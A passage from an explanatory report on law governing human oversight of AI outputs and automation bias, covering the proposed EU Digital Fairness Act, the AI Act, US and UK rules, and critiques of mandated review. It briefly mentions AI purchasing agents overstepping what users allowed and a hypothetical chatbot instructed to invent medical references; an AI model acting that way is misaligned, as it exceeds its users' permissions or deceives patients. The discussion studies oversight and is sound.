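On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover many more companies. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface for consumers, and the Commission could fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases. The Act isn't law yet. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted on 4 December that it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

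The proposal covers more companies than Article 25 of the DSA but seems to protect a narrower range of decisions. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation matter because of their economic effects. EU consumer law also relies heavily on the idea of a transactional decision, broadly a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product, which wouldn't include emailing a landlord. UK consumer law uses a similar concept, so a British tenant would face the same difficulty.

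There may be a way round this. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. If a company knew that a fifth of its chatbot's housing answers were wrong and hid this, a regulator could argue that it misled people into staying with a product they would otherwise have left. A missing source link would be harder to challenge this way, because the regulator would have to show that it changed whether people used the chatbot, not just whether they checked its answers.

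The proposal also blacklists designs that would always be unfair. The examples in Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) include fake notifications and pre-ticked boxes that add a charge. None of these examples concerns checking information, but the Commission could add entries to the blacklist without a full legislative procedure.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, called for a broader rule requiring "equal friction" in choices that protect people's rights, so that an interface would count as deceptive if refusing was harder than accepting. The proposal already has a similar rule for subscriptions, under which ending a contract could be no more burdensome than signing up (Legal 500, *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*, 2026). It is less clear that equal friction would apply to rejecting a chatbot's answer, because that doesn't usually involve exercising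 a right.

The proposal deals more directly with AI agents that buy things. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that met criteria such as a price above a set limit, or none. If the agent's provider received a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation.

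This would spare people repeated approval prompts, but it might not protect them very well. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer oversteps than those who decided on each action. The disclosure rule seems more promising because it adds a prompt only where the provider has a reason to steer the buyer.

### Dark patterns in US law

The US has no general federal law on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, along with a 2010 law on online subscriptions. In its largest case of this kind, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

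The general ban on deceptive practices also applies outside subscriptions. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It would be easy to bring a case against a company that promised to check every answer against its sources and didn't, but harder if the company had promised nothing and left out the links.

The FTC could call the second design unfair if it showed that the design causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The company would reply that the tenant could have avoided the harm with a three-minute check. The FTC might answer that people can't reasonably check everything and that nothing on the screen showed which answers were doubtful. That seems fair, but most dark pattern cases have concerned unwanted charges or personal data collection,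 so it is hard to predict what a court would decide.

California's privacy regulations come closest to requiring equal effort. When a business offers a choice about personal data, the path to the more private option must not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. An interface can also be a dark pattern even if the business didn't intend it. These rules cover privacy choices, not AI outputs, but they show that a regulator can write an equal-effort rule that doesn't require proof of intent.

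### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education and asylum cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. They point out that a design that encourages automation bias doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. An ordinary chatbot that answers a tenant's question is therefore usually outside Article 14, however hard its answers are to check. A tool that follows only rules written by people, like the Home Office's IPIC, might not even count as AI under the Act.

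The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", including through suitable interface tools. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

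The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

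According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules cover systems already in use only if someone substantially modifies them, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore spend years using a 2026 interface that favours acceptance. Many systems will probably lose this exemption because suppliers update them so often, but that depends on which updates count as substantial.

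### Who has to act, and whether an opportunity is enough

Article 14 puts the main duties on the provider, which develops the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them, as set out in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no deployer duties, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026).

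Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the division of duties between provider and deployer doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider must make people aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A clear notice from the provider may not help an official who has 40 cases to finish by the end of the day. The deployer's duty to support overseers might include giving them enough time, but Article 26 doesn't specify how much.

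Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, without requiring them to do so. In one notable exception, at least two competent people must separately verify a high-risk system's identification of someone from their face or other physical features before a deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the Act sets no minimum for how often people check outputs or how many errors they catch.

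The word "effectively" allows a stricter reading. In the invented council, officials caught far fewer seeded errors when rejecting meant filling in a long form. A regulator could reasonably argue that this screen did not let officials oversee the tool effectively, even though the screen had a reject button. The provider would point out that Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate". No court can settle this under Article 14 until the rules apply.

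Proof would be difficult under either reading. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is often difficult or impossible to identify the right decision, and so to show that automation bias led someone away from it. Seeded errors avoid this problem when there is a clear answer, for example when the tool has read the wrong applicant's file, but they help much less when the choice is between two good applicants for the same job.

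Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Such a standard could, for example, have providers measure how long it takes to accept and to reject an output, and then test how many known errors people catch. Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects.

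### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also banned some manipulative systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The ban covers systems whose subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

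Unlike most consumer law, the ban explicitly protects third parties. It can apply when a recruiter makes the distorted decision and an applicant suffers the harm. It can also apply when the technique distorts decisions without being intended to.

The other conditions are hard to meet. A five-minute rejection form is hard to call deceptive, because the recruiter can see exactly what it requires. A missing link conceals nothing either, and a £50 mistake is probably not significant harm. The ban would more plausibly apply if a company instructed a chatbot to invent medical references so that patients would not seek a second opinion.

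### When a human reviewer counts

Data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer makes an important decision about them, so it needs a way to tell real human review from a formality.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since these rules took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But if a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, they have to tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. EU law still generally bans such decisions, with exceptions.

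Under the AI guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the system, and must weigh its recommendation along with other information. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high agreement rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers failed to assess the outputs.

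The ICO's first findings, published in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*, draw on evidence from more than 30 employers. The regulator concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without the safeguards that the law requires. It also found that employers with meaningful human involvement needed to apply it consistently to every candidate at the same stage.

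These employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit or investigate them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is. Employers with something to hide may not have volunteered, so the problem could be worse than the ICO found. The same legal test is central to Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's immigration tools.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define human review in more detail. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with rules that include notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

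Both tests are stricter than a rule that only gives the reviewer a right to override, because they depend on what the reviewer does. A recruiter who accepts each score after two seconds would fail the Californian test even with full authority to reject. But neither test measures how hard the screen makes it to reject an output, or whether the reviewer is good at finding errors.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The agency couldn't rely on the fact that someone at the bank formally made the final decision.

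### Medical software that doctors can review

Under a 2016 US statute, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so medical device law does not apply to it. One condition is that the software enables clinicians to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

This test also concerns whether users have the opportunity to check the output. The tool that recommends antibiotic doses might pass if it displayed the kidney test and the guideline behind each dose, even if busy doctors never read them. The maker would then not have to do the usability testing that the FDA expects for devices, which could show whether doctors caught wrong doses. The exemption therefore depends on clinicians using the information, but removes one of the main ways to find out whether they do.

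In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives one specific recommendation. The 2022 version had treated such software as a medical device, partly because a single answer is more likely to cause automation bias than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

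The change is defensible, since padding a list with unsuitable drugs would help nobody. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and if that judgement is wrong for a particular patient, the doctor won't see an alternative that might prompt them to notice the error. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption because clinicians may not have time to review its output.

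### One rejection form under each rule

The recruiter's software from earlier, with its five-minute written explanation for each rejection, is a useful test.

| Rule | Does it reach the form? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | No | The software is not an online platform |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | No | The recruiter is not acting as a consumer |
| US dark pattern rules | Unlikely | They mainly protect what consumers buy or agree to |
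| AI Act, Article 14 | Perhaps, from December 2027 | Recruitment can be high-risk, but the recruiter can still override |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Almost certainly not | The form is open about what it requires |
| UK data protection law | Indirectly | Rubber-stamped scores may count as solely automated decisions |
| California's regulations | Indirectly, by January 2027 | A recruiter who doesn't analyse the score doesn't count as human involvement |

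The consumer rules don't cover this case because the recruiter uses the software at work and the applicant never sees the screen. The earlier argument for treating such a form as a dark pattern relied on harm to the applicant, but dark pattern law mostly protects the person using the interface.

Even the two data protection rules don't require a shorter form. A UK employer that failed the test could keep the five-minute explanation and give applicants a way to contest their scores. That would help some applicants, but it would also make them responsible for finding errors when they may not know anything went wrong.

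The UK test gives employers one good reason to change the form. To show that recruiters genuinely assessed the scores they accepted, an employer needs evidence about acceptances, which this form doesn't record. Asking for reasons in a sample of both accepted and overridden scores, as in the council's equal-effort design, would provide it.

### Powers to obtain the evidence

Outside auditors often can't get the logs and test results they need, but a few laws could help. Under Article 40 of the DSA, approved researchers can ask very large platforms and search engines for data on systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI how often people open ChatGPT's sources. Other researchers, including those at non-profits,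 can get data that is publicly accessible on these services.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further in individual cases. According to Legal 500, Article 34 would let a court or regulator demand evidence about how a practice is designed, how it operates and how it affects consumers, and a company's refusal could count against it. The evidence could include a message showing that the company kept a design after learning that it hid errors. This power would not cover tools sold only to businesses or public bodies. For such tools in the UK, the ICO can demand information from an organisation that it suspects of breaking data protection law.

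### Whether mandated review legitimises rubber-stamping

Ben Green, a US researcher on government algorithms, thinks that laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, so governments can adopt flawed tools on the grounds that a human is in charge. When something goes wrong, the official who clicked "accept" takes the blame instead of the agency and its supplier.

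Much of the evidence on checking supports the first objection, including Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands and the study of radiologists. Others share the second objection. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Some of the rules above benefit companies that can show a human is able to review outputs, whether or not that person catches any errors. In California, a business with a qualifying human reviewer avoids the duties on automated decisions. In US medicine, software can fall outside device law if its recommendations are reviewable.

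Defenders of human review can reply that weak review is better than none in some settings, since even inattentive reviewers catch some errors. Without a right to override, an official who noticed a mistake could not stop it. Under the ICO's approach, adding a token reviewer doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one, so it gives an employer no legal advantage.

This reply works only if regulators examine what reviewers do, and the ICO based its recruitment findings on voluntary conversations. It also doesn't resolve the point about blame, because a reviewer who catches most errors may still be blamed for the ones they miss.

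Green proposes conditions for relying on human review rather than simply abolishing it. Agencies would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. For its parking permits, the council would have to test whether officials catch deliberately planted errors before the tool handled a real application. Testing would take time and money, and many smaller bodies would struggle to do it well. But without it, a council has little basis for promising applicants that its officials will catch mistakes.
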